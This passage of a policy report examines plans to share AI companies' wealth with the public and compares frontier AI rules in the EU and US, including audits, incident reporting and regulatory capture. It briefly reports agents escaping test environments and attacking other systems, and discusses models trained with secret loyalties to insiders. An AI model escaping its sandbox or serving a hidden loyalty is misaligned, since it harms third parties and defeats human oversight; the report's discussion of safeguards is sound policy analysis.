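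The other forum is the United Nations (UN), where developing countries wanted to negotiate because each member has a vote and the OECD's rich members have less control. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 119 to 9, with 43 abstentions, to approve the outline of a tax convention whose aims include taxing very rich people effectively. The United States left the talks in early 2025. *The US Threat to Global Tax Reform* (Stiglitz and Ghosh, 2025) groups this departure with the American government's rejection of the OECD tax and its threats of tariffs against countries whose taxes it dislikes. The remaining governments aim to finish the text in late 2027, and it will bind only countries that ratify it. Nearly a third of the world's billionaires are American, including most of those who made their fortunes from AI.

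## Plans to give the public a share of AI companies

A public stake in AI companies would make citizens part-owners, so their income would grow with the companies' value without depending on new taxes. Most plans now under discussion date from 2026, and several come from the companies themselves. Some would give people shares, and others only money.

| Plan | Who would own or receive what | Who decides how to use it | What triggers payment | What makes it binding |
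|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Recipients around the world get part of a company's profits | Whoever the contract names | Profits above a set share of world output | A contract signed in advance |
| Sanders bill | The US government gets half the shares | The federal government | Passage of the law | Federal law |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Citizens get the returns on a broad investment fund | Not settled | Returns on the investments | Nothing until Congress acts |
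| Bridgewater's tax | The government gets revenue but no shares | The government | Use of AI | Tax law |
| Anthropic's fund | A company-owned fund gets 5 percent of the shares | The company | The fund's own decision to give | Mainly the company's own rules |
| Musk's gift | Each American child gets a SpaceX share | Musk, then the children's families | The transfer, promised for 2027 | Nothing until the transfer |

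### Sharing profits by contract

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford proposed the Windfall Clause, a promise by AI companies to share enormous profits. In their example schedule, a company that signs owes nothing on profits below 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of output, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that.

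With world output at roughly $120 trillion a year, a company that earned $200 billion, which would make it one of the most profitable in history, would owe only $0.8 billion. One that earned $2 trillion would owe about $171 billion, or some $21 for each person on Earth. Signing may win a company goodwill. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that American law allows directors to make such a promise because courts give them wide discretion over charitable giving.

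The plan's main weakness is that it takes effect late. Like a tax on profits, it collects little from a leading company that reinvests its earnings. By the time the company owed a large sum, it could afford to fight the contract in every court, or might have moved its best business to an affiliate that never signed.

### Stakes and taxes set by law

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own its share from the start. A bill he proposed in June would impose a 50 percent levy on AI companies, paid in shares (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). He argues that the public should share in the wealth because AI is built on the work of millions of writers and artists. This is a compensatory argument, like the one for taxing the rich in wartime. Half of a company worth $1.5 trillion would come to about $2,200 for each US resident.

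Congress, the president and the courts could each block the bill. Companies would probably argue that it takes their property without the compensation the Constitution requires. If Congress does not pass the bill by January 2027, it lapses and Sanders will have to reintroduce it. But public ownership has support outside the left. In June President Trump said he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public", and his administration had already taken stakes in companies such as Intel and US Steel.

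In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI-driven growth across many companies and pay the returns directly to people, according to Boston 25 News. A broad fund has an advantage over a stake in today's leaders because it could also buy shares in a company that overtakes them. OpenAI has not settled who would pay for the fund. Zuckerman says economists warn that the US government would have to borrow because it runs a deficit. If the government borrowed $1 trillion at 4 percent and the shares returned 7 percent, it would gain $30 billion a year, or about $88 per resident. If the shares fell 30 percent, taxpayers would lose $300 billion.

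The hedge fund Bridgewater has proposed a tax on the use of AI. It can raise money long before AI companies are profitable. For example, a 10 percent tax on $100 billion of AI sales would bring in $10 billion even if the sellers made a loss. But customers would bear part of the cost, and some of them would use less AI. A tax on sales would also miss a developer that kept its best system for its own research, so the government would have to measure computing as well. The tax would not give the public any ownership of AI companies, and a later Congress could repeal it.

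### Anthropic's 5 percent

On 18 October 2026, a month before it listed on the stock market, Anthropic pledged 5 percent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the fund might make large donations to charities or pay "specific populations" directly, and gives AI's effect on workers as an example of a problem the fund could address.

Five percent of a $2 trillion company is worth $100 billion. Divided equally, that would be a one-time payment of about $290 for each US resident, or about $12 for each person on Earth. *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic reached a value of roughly $2 trillion when trading opened on 19 November at $111.50 a share. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the shares closed at $88.91 the next day. At that price, the fund's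 stake of nearly 850 million shares was worth about $76 billion. If the fund kept the shares and paid out 5 percent of their value each year, every American would receive about $11 a year.

The pledge needed shareholders' approval. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, relaying a TechCrunch article, reports that the fund has received its shares. This implies that the shareholders approved the pledge. But WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, also published after the listing, still describes the 5 percent as a plan.

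The board can, but does not have to, add another 2 percent of the shares to the stake for every 50 percent rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline. UA.News gives the listing price of $83 as the baseline, so the first increase could come at about $124.50. Anthropic's announcement is unclear on whether later steps are each 50 percent of the original value or 50 percent above the previous step. If the company's value rose tenfold, the first reading would allow 18 steps and a stake of 41 percent, and the second would allow five steps and a stake of 15 percent.

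The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) wholly owned by Anthropic, so nobody outside Anthropic gains anything until the fund gives something away. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, told the Associated Press that the pledge was "more of an intention to do things in the future". American foundations must distribute at least 5 percent of their assets a year and file public tax returns, but an LLC does not have to do either. If returns rise as far as Trammell and Patel expect, even the foundation rule could become too weak, because a foundation could pay out 5 percent a year and still grow rapidly.

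The people who control Anthropic also control the fund. According to Zinner, the seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, which elects three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four, and its trustees choose their own successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic also commits, as a public benefit corporation, to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with large enough holdings can sue to enforce that duty, so a displaced worker who thought the fund should have paid her could not sue.

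The founders have also promised to give away 80 percent of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Together with the fund and a programme that matches employees' donations, about a fifth of the company is now promised for public purposes. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, warns in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that charities tend to reorient their programmes "toward where the money is". Organisations that might otherwise criticise AI companies could also adjust their work to attract these large sums.

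OpenAI already has a larger arrangement of this kind. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the company and held a 26 percent stake, worth about $130 billion, after a restructuring in 2025. It has so far committed $1 billion to grants.

### Musk's gift to children

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, replied to Anthropic's announcement by recommending that Anthropic give shares directly to the public. He then said he would give one SpaceX share to "every kid in America" in 2027. Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* counts about 73 million children and values the gift at almost $11 billion, or $148 each. The shares would make up roughly 0.6 percent of SpaceX, too little to give the children any say in how it is run. Musk called it the first of many gifts but gave no details.

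Musk's promise is only a social media post until he transfers the shares. After that, it would be harder to undo than Anthropic's pledge, because Musk could recover the shares only by buying them back or by persuading a government to take them from millions of families. Anthropic can keep its fund's money by doing nothing.

But families might sell their shares. In 1992 Russia began giving almost every citizen a voucher to buy shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply, and managers and a few investors gained control of the most valuable firms. A fund whose owners cannot sell their stakes avoids this problem, but its owners have to trust the people who manage it.

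### What oil funds had that AI funds lack

Norway and Alaska show that a public fund can last for decades. Norway claimed the resources under its part of the North Sea in 1963, six years before companies made the first big oil find there. The companies needed state licences and now pay 78 percent tax on their oil profits. Parliament created the fund in 1990, and the first deposit followed in 1996. Zuckerman puts its value at well over $2 trillion, more than $390,000 per citizen. Under a rule that the main parties support, the government aims to spend about 3 percent of the fund each year, now about $11,700 per citizen. The money goes into the government budget rather than to individuals.

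Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend directly from a state fund since 1982. Voters created the fund in 1976, eight years after the discovery of the state's largest oil field, by amending the constitution to save at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties. The constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut the payment from about $2,050 to $1,022 because falling oil prices had caused a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year. The 2025 dividend was $1,000. Although the dividend was very popular and Alaskans could vote, they could not make their government keep using the old formula to set it.

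Both governments owned the oil before anyone got rich from it, and no company could move the field to a country with lower taxes. AI companies already have private owners, and they can build their next data centre abroad. Owning shares partly solves this problem, because shareholders have a claim on a company's profits wherever it earns them. But if a new company in another country overtook Anthropic, Anthropic's shareholders would have no claim on the new company. Norway does not face this risk with its oil, which it owns whichever company pumps it.

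Governments control some things that AI companies need and cannot move, such as land, water and connections to the power grid. They could demand shares in return for access to them. A state that asked for too much would lose the project to another state, so this works best where electricity is scarce and many developers want it. It also works only before the company builds, while the government can still refuse.

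### What would hold owners to a promise

Both companies made their promises while the public could still put pressure on them. In a June 2026 Pew survey that the Los Angeles Times cites, 71 percent of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 64 percent in 2024. In November, voters elected many Democrats who were sceptical of data centres. Sharing wealth is a reasonable response to that pressure, but the companies may lose their reason to keep sharing if workers and voters lose their influence.

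Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson found the same commitment problem in nineteenth-century Europe. Workers could occasionally threaten a revolution, for example during a bad harvest or a slump. Elites could promise them higher wages or help for the poor, but had an incentive to stop paying once the crisis ended. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites extended the vote to make their promises of redistribution credible, because workers who could vote could keep demanding it after the threat of revolution had passed.

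A simplified version of their model shows when money alone is enough to prevent a revolution. Suppose a revolution would leave workers better off by 3 units a year, and owners can pay them at most 10 in any year when they threaten one. If workers can make a serious threat every other year, they can expect up to 5 a year on average, so they have no reason to revolt. If they can do so only one year in ten, they can expect at most 1 a year on average, so they do better to revolt while they can. To prevent that, owners have to give them lasting power. If workers can never make a serious threat, owners don't need to offer them anything.

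Full automation could put workers in that last position, because owners would no longer have to fear a strike or a mutinous army. Workers would probably lose their bargaining power in stages, starting in the occupations automated first. Their best chance to get a binding share may therefore come while employers still need most of them.

Historians and economists disagree about how much fear drove the extension of the vote. Britain extended it in 1832 after riots, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, said he was reforming to prevent a revolution. The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that many members of the elite wanted a wider electorate because it would push politicians to spend on public goods such as sewers instead of favours for their supporters. That motive might weaken too, since owners who employed nobody would gain less from a healthy and educated population. The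 vote was also at best a weak guarantee of heavy taxes on the rich, since Scheve and Stasavage found that universal male suffrage did little to raise top tax rates. It may have helped workers more through schools and pensions.

Trammell and Patel reply that democracy could survive even if labour became nearly useless. They consider it hopeless to steer technology so that production always needs workers, an approach close to Johnson's remedy. They think people would have to get power in some other way, just as they now go to the gym for the fitness that physical work once gave them. One source they suggest is the capacity for destruction, though Mowshowitz has challenged them on this. They also suggest ownership, arguing that cash payments would leave control of the economy with its existing owners, whereas redistributing capital would spread power as well as income.

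This favours shares over cheques, but shares are only as secure as the courts and police that protect them. Trammell and Patel accept that democracy may not survive full automation by default. If a small group controlled the security forces, it could cancel everyone else's shares as easily as it could abolish elections. Broad ownership is more useful before such a takeover, when it can give millions of people a reason and the means to resist.

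### Bargaining over data

Workers may also have some leverage as producers of information. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and others whose work trains AI bargain with developers through organisations they trust. These organisations could negotiate payment, limits on how developers use the work, and reports on how developers have used it.

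The case for bargaining together begins with the low cost of copying information. An article may take a month to write, but another copy costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price toward zero. Copyright and the effort of extracting useful ideas from a text have let the people who produce information keep some of the reward. Vincent and colleagues expect AI to make that extraction much easier, so that most of the value goes to whoever has the computing power to exploit the information. At the extreme, they fear a "capital singularity", in which one or a few actors would hold nearly all financial and market power.

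This approach faces Olson's free-rider problem. If a thousand newspapers refuse to sell their articles and one agrees, the developer still gets news articles, and the newspaper that sold keeps the fee. The group would need to control data that a developer could not easily replace, such as new medical data or most of the journalism in a language. It would also need protection from antitrust law, and Vincent and colleagues want governments to grant exemptions. They also ask researchers for better ways to measure how much a given dataset improves a model.

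In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle a lawsuit that authors had brought as a group over pirated copies of roughly 500,000 books. But the judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the authors would not have had this leverage if Anthropic had bought a copy of each book. Information producers could earn more by bargaining over new data, as long as developers need people to produce it. If AI systems learned mainly from their own experiments, these producers would lose their leverage, much as other workers might.

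### When the state owns the companies it regulates

Zuckerman objects that a public fund might mainly protect AI companies from regulation and competition. A government already has some financial interest in these companies through taxes. At a corporate tax rate of 21 percent, a safety rule that cost a company $10 billion in profit would cost the US Treasury $2.1 billion. If the government also owned half the shares, it would lose half of the remaining $7.9 billion too, for a total loss of about $6 billion. Citizens who relied on the dividend might also oppose the rule.

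In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the ethical rules under which its sovereign wealth fund sells its shares in certain companies. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in some of the largest technology firms. A month later President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, which export controls had prevented, and that the government would take 25 percent of the revenue. He had other reasons for allowing the sales, but the payment gave the government a financial interest in a trade it had restricted for national security.

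A government can still be strict with a company it owns. Norway taxed carbon emissions from offshore oil production in 1991, when the state owned all of Statoil, the largest producer. It has kept its high taxes on oil profits since then, though it has also continued to license new drilling. But Norway had other large industries and a strong parliament before the oil money arrived. A government that depended on AI companies for most of its revenue would find it harder to be strict with them.

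The effect of a public stake also depends on whether the shares carry votes. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 percent, but according to Zinner neither stake carries a general vote. If a public stake worked the same way, citizens would receive income while the founders kept control. If the government held half the votes, whoever ran it could choose the companies' directors and might gain control of their AI.

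Norway reduces both dangers by limiting its fund to 10 percent of any company's voting shares and investing only abroad, so the government seldom regulates companies the fund partly owns. An American fund could adopt the same ownership limit, but investing only abroad would exclude most of the leading AI companies.

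## Rules for frontier AI in the United States and the European Union

A government can regulate an AI company without owning any part of it. Laws, budgets and votes are easy to count, so they offer the most direct test of the claim that nobody is making a political effort to prevent a winner-take-all outcome. By the end of 2026, the European Union could order a frontier model off its market, several American states had AI laws, and members of Congress had proposed more than a dozen others. Nearly all of these rules aim to prevent accidents and misuse, and very few deal with who ends up with the wealth or the power.

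### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission's original draft of the AI Act, proposed in April 2021, did not cover general-purpose models. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the European Parliament insisted on including them. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the proposed duties for these models with self-regulation, partly to protect young European companies such as Mistral, but they eventually accepted binding rules. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, more than five years after its proposal. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

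The EU AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as biological attacks, hacking and loss of human control. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual sales or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

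A developer with sales of 50 billion euros would therefore risk a fine of at most 1.5 billion. It might accept that if it expected to gain a permanent lead by breaking the rules. Losing its European customers would hurt it more. When a journalist asked on 11 September about OpenAI agents that had escaped from their test environments and attacked other companies' systems, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. A recall would not stop the developer from training the model or using it outside Europe.

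In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about safety, security and outside testing. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), and in October the Commission was still reviewing the replies.

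It is unclear how much these requests pressure a company that would rather not answer. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office titled the requests "Simple request for information." Under the act's rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it replies with false information. But Mondaq describes requests to model developers as legally binding. A court would probably settle the question after the first refusal.

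The Commission is also building secure facilities where it can test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until they are ready, it relies heavily on what developers report about their own models.

While the Commission was gaining these powers, the EU postponed the act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems. The Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, moved the rules from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. High-risk systems include those that help decide whom to hire, who gets a loan or welfare payment, and whom the police investigate. The postponed rules require record-keeping and human oversight, and they do more than any other part of the act to hold employers and officials accountable for how they use AI on other people.

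### State laws and attempts to override them

California acted faster than the European Union. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024 and signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act a year later. Since January 2026, frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have had to publish and follow plans for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

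New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles the Californian law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Neither law requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. Other states regulate particular uses of AI. In Illinois, for example, employers must tell workers when they use AI in hiring, promotion or dismissal, and may not use it in ways that discriminate.

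Technology companies would prefer one national standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an industry association's count of 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131. Matt Schruers, who leads the association, says that conflicting rules burden smaller businesses most. He cited states that require companies to check users' ages but limit the personal information they may collect to do it (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The association also estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, but this estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

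The first attempt to override state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump tried to act without Congress. He ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would displace parts of laws like Colorado's. Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor an agency can cancel a state law.

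Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on it, with one that mainly requires companies to notify people. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the original law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The lawsuits may have added to the pressure to replace it, though Colorado's governor had disliked it since he signed it in 2024. Connecticut, by contrast, passed a broad AI law in 2026 over the industry's objections.

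The most advanced proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would have to report incidents, undergo independent audits and carry out continuing safety assessments. The secretary of commerce could also suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". In return, the original bill would have barred states from adding their own requirements in three areas, including audits and incident reports. After the November elections, Trahan announced a version that would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to it by the end of the month.

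### The White House Accord and the federal testing centre

The US federal government still relies mainly on promises from frontier developers. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a responsible board committee, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A few days later, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy.

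The FTC has more legal power over these companies than the accord does, because it enforces the general law against unfair and deceptive business practices. On 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. It can compel companies to produce documents, and it could act against one that misled the public about its safety measures. It needs no new AI law to do this, but it cannot limit how much power a company acquires if the company is truthful.

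The federal government's main source of technical expertise on frontier AI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small Commerce Department unit that tests models for dangerous capabilities. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the center receives $10 million a year and has stopped publishing its findings. The department hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of the center's parent institute has been standing in since.

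In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some observers think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention, but critics fear the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. The centre has no secure basis in law, though a House committee approved a bill in June that would give it one and authorize its funding (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)).

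### Staff, budgets and pay

Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work to CAISI with about eight times the budget. It has more than 100 technical staff and has advertised research jobs at up to about £145,000 a year. That is high for a British civil servant, but the Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. An award of that size is more than a seventh of CAISI's budget.

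| What the money pays for | Amount |
|---|---|
| CAISSI, for a year | $10 million |
| UK AI Security Institute, for a year | about $80 million |
| Meta's federal lobbying in 2025 | about $26 million |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, July to September 2026 | nearly $10 billion |

At that rate, Anthropic spends as much on compute every two and a quarter hours as CAISI receives in a year. The comparison exaggerates the gap in one respect, since testing a model costs far less than training it. A few dozen skilled testers can learn a lot if a developer gives them free access, but the government learns only what the developer lets them see. The British institute has this weakness too, because no British law requires companies to submit their models or to delay a release if a test goes badly.

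The EU's AI Office has legal powers that the other two bodies lack. In 2025 the Commission put its staff at more than 125, but that figure includes people who fund research and promote the use of AI. The office has to review dozens of companies' replies, assess the most advanced models, handle complaints and oversee the AI in large online platforms. It can call on a panel of 60 outside scientists. That might be enough people to supervise a handful of frontier developers in normal times, but it could be too few if several developers had serious incidents in the same month, as happened in the summer of 2026.

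Pay also affects how independent a regulator can be. An official who expects to earn several times as much at a laboratory next year has a reason to avoid offending it. Governments could raise salaries or ban such moves for a time, but a ban would make it harder to recruit officials.

### What the rules are for

The aims of the main measures are easier to compare side by side.

| Measure | Main aim | Effect on concentrated wealth or power |
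|---|---|---|
| EU duties for advanced models | Preventing accidents and misuse | Some protection against tampering by insiders |
| EU high-risk rules, postponed | Safe and fair decisions about individuals | Limits on how employers and officials use AI |
| California's law | Preventing accidents and misuse | Reports to the state on risks from internal use |
| New York's law | Preventing accidents and misuse | Little |
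| White House Accord | Better internal controls | None that anyone can enforce |
| FRONTIER Act, proposed | Preventing accidents and misuse | In the new version, disclosure when AI helps build its successors |
| Sanders's 50 percent levy, proposed | Sharing wealth | Public ownership of half of each AI company |

Proposals in Congress follow the same pattern. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists 13 bills and frameworks under frontier safety and cybersecurity. Twelve deal with dangerous models, security breaches or loss of control. The exception is Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which would let AI agents that act for consumers use the major online platforms, and so might weaken those platforms' hold on their customers. Warner has also proposed a fund for retraining workers, financed by revenue connected with data centres. It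 would help people who lose their jobs but would not change who owns the companies.

This count understates the political effort to address concentration, because much of that effort is in competition and tax law. The Digital Markets Act, for example, does more to limit large platforms than the AI Act. But neither competition law nor tax law deals with someone using AI to take control of a government, so if AI law leaves out that danger, there may be no law that covers it.

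Legislators have good reasons to start with accidents. A hacked company or a poisoned water supply has identifiable victims, and hardly anyone defends the outcome. To limit concentrated power, legislators have to name the people who hold too much of it, and those people will object. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) give another reason in *The Digital Gorilla*. They argue that lawmakers treat AI like a product, and that product law covers whether a particular use is safe when it reaches the market, after developers have decided what the system can do and who controls it. They propose treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and enterprises, with checks and balances among all four.

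Their diagnosis fits the European act well, because the act's risk categories depend mostly on how people use a system. Their remedy is less convincing as protection against a single winner. If a chief executive secretly controls an AI system that runs a ministry, calling the system an actor in its own right could draw attention away from the person giving it orders.

### Secret use of AI by those who control it

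Someone who runs an AI laboratory could misuse a model from the inside by training it to be secretly loyal to them, as in the coups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. In *Extreme power concentration*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours adds that AI systems could pass this loyalty on to successors they help train.

No law in force in the United States or the EU makes it a specific offence to train a secret loyalty into a model, though several rules come close. California, for example, requires large developers to send the state government summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of frontier models. But the law defines a catastrophic risk by harms such as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from a weapon, a crime or a system that escapes control. A founder who quietly used an unreleased model to outmanoeuvre his board and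 regulators might never cause such harm.

The AI Office asked developers how they protect models against threats from people as well as from AI. Good security would stop a rogue engineer from altering a model, but it might not stop the chief executive, to whom the security team normally answers. The preamble to the AI Act suggests that the act's duties do not apply to a model a company uses only internally, as long as the model is not essential to a product and does not affect individuals' rights. If a firm kept its most powerful model for its own research, that model could fall under this exception. The act also does not apply to AI that governments use exclusively for military or national security purposes.

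American defence policy requires commanders to keep appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but the Defense Department wrote that policy and can change it. Many other limits on military AI depend on contracts, as a dispute in early 2026 showed. Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. A supplier's refusal can delay a government that wants such systems, at least until it finds another supplier.

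Better protection is possible with existing science. 80,000 Hours considers audits of a model's goals and stronger internal security quite workable. Congress could require the auditors in the FRONTIER Act to look for hidden loyalties. Developers could keep tamper-proof records of who used their most capable models and for what, and armed forces could use other suppliers' systems to test each supplier's own. The whistleblower channels that California and the AI Office already run could cover secret control as well as physical danger. Audits would be least reliable if the people who built in a hidden loyalty had much better AI than the auditors.

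These protections would also have to be hard for the people they restrain to remove. 80,000 Hours warns that someone in authority may remove a safeguard when it becomes inconvenient. Moving CAISSI's leadership to the White House illustrates the problem, because officials who report to the president's staff are badly placed to find out whether an AI system is loyal to the president. An auditor who answered to Congress or the courts would be harder to silence.

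The organisation knows of only a few dozen people who work on reducing this risk, fewer than the British institute has technical staff. It points out that most powerful people would benefit from preventing a takeover, since they would lose their positions if a rival succeeded. Olson expected small groups like this to organise, though they may protect themselves from one another and leave everybody else no better off.

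### Whether rules favour the companies they regulate

Stricter rules might themselves produce a single winner if the leading firms wrote them. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the founding text on regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions shift toward the interests of the industry it oversees, the American economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation. They do so because the state can do things for them that they cannot do for themselves, such as pay subsidies, keep out newcomers, hold back rival products and fix prices. By then, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

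Stigler argues that voters let industries obtain favourable rules because political decisions involve everyone, including people with no stake in them. A person who never flies has no reason to study airline rules but still helps elect the politicians who make them. Airlines study the rules closely and can offer politicians votes, money and jobs in return for favourable ones.

Licensing is the clearest danger because it could entrench the current leader in AI. Suppose developers needed a government licence before releasing a frontier model and each application took a year. The leader could keep selling its licensed model, while a newcomer with a better one would earn nothing and might run out of money. Even without licensing, a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue pays 0.05 percent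 of it, and one with $100 million pays 10 percent.

In *The political economy of artificial intelligence* (Washington Examiner), the economist Sebastien Laye expects guardrails to become "moats" that protect the leading firms. He argues that lawmakers know little about AI, so they ask those firms what to do. He compares this with the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. In his view, the act strengthened big banks that could afford large compliance departments.

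The usual reply is that the rules apply only above a certain size. California's main duties begin at $500 million in revenue, so the smaller firm in the example would pay nothing for them. Compute thresholds work similarly. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 percent of its maximum speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, reaching the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours, or about $140 million at $2 an hour. A developer that can spend that much on a single training run can probably afford an audit.

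The protection weakens over time unless Congress updates the threshold. If the price of computing fell by 30 percent a year, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $23 million after five years, and the law would reach much smaller firms. The threshold also doesn't help challengers that are large enough to cross it but still trying to catch up, and these are the firms that matter most for preventing a lasting winner. For them, the form of the rule matters more than its cost, because having to wait for permission could protect the leader, while having to publish a safety plan delays nobody.

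The industry's behaviour gives Stigler's theory mixed support. If regulation mainly protected incumbents, they ought to want more of it. Laye himself says that when he asked who was lobbying for lighter rules, the answer was always the largest firms. Anthropic, the main exception, has supported state and federal safety laws. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused it of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. The laws Anthropic supported apply to Anthropic and exempt most start-ups, which weakens the accusation. However, rules that cost every large developer the same amount hurt the richest ones least.

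Capture can also take the form of weak rules. Six of the companies that a federal AI law would regulate signed the White House Accord, and they can choose and pay the auditors it calls for. An auditor that gets most of its income from one company has a reason to be lenient.

### Election money and voters

Two groups with opposing views on AI regulation spent money to influence the elections of November 2026. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, which favours stricter rules, spent more than $63 million. Its backers include Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, spent at least $54 million. Its donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

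The side with concentrated interests did not spend far more than its opponents, contrary to what Olson's theory would suggest. This was mainly because the money for stricter rules also came from a small group with a great deal at stake, so ordinary citizens did not have to organise to pay for it. The citizens' side therefore depends on a few rich donors, one of them a leading AI company whose interests could change.

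Public First backed 17 congressional candidates, of whom 10 won, and Leading the Future backed 48, of whom 41 won. These results are weak evidence of which message was more popular, because many of Leading the Future's candidates ran in safe seats. Public First spent an average of $3.7 million per candidate, and Leading the Future spent $1.1 million. Their most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, lost that race even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, won a seat in Congress.

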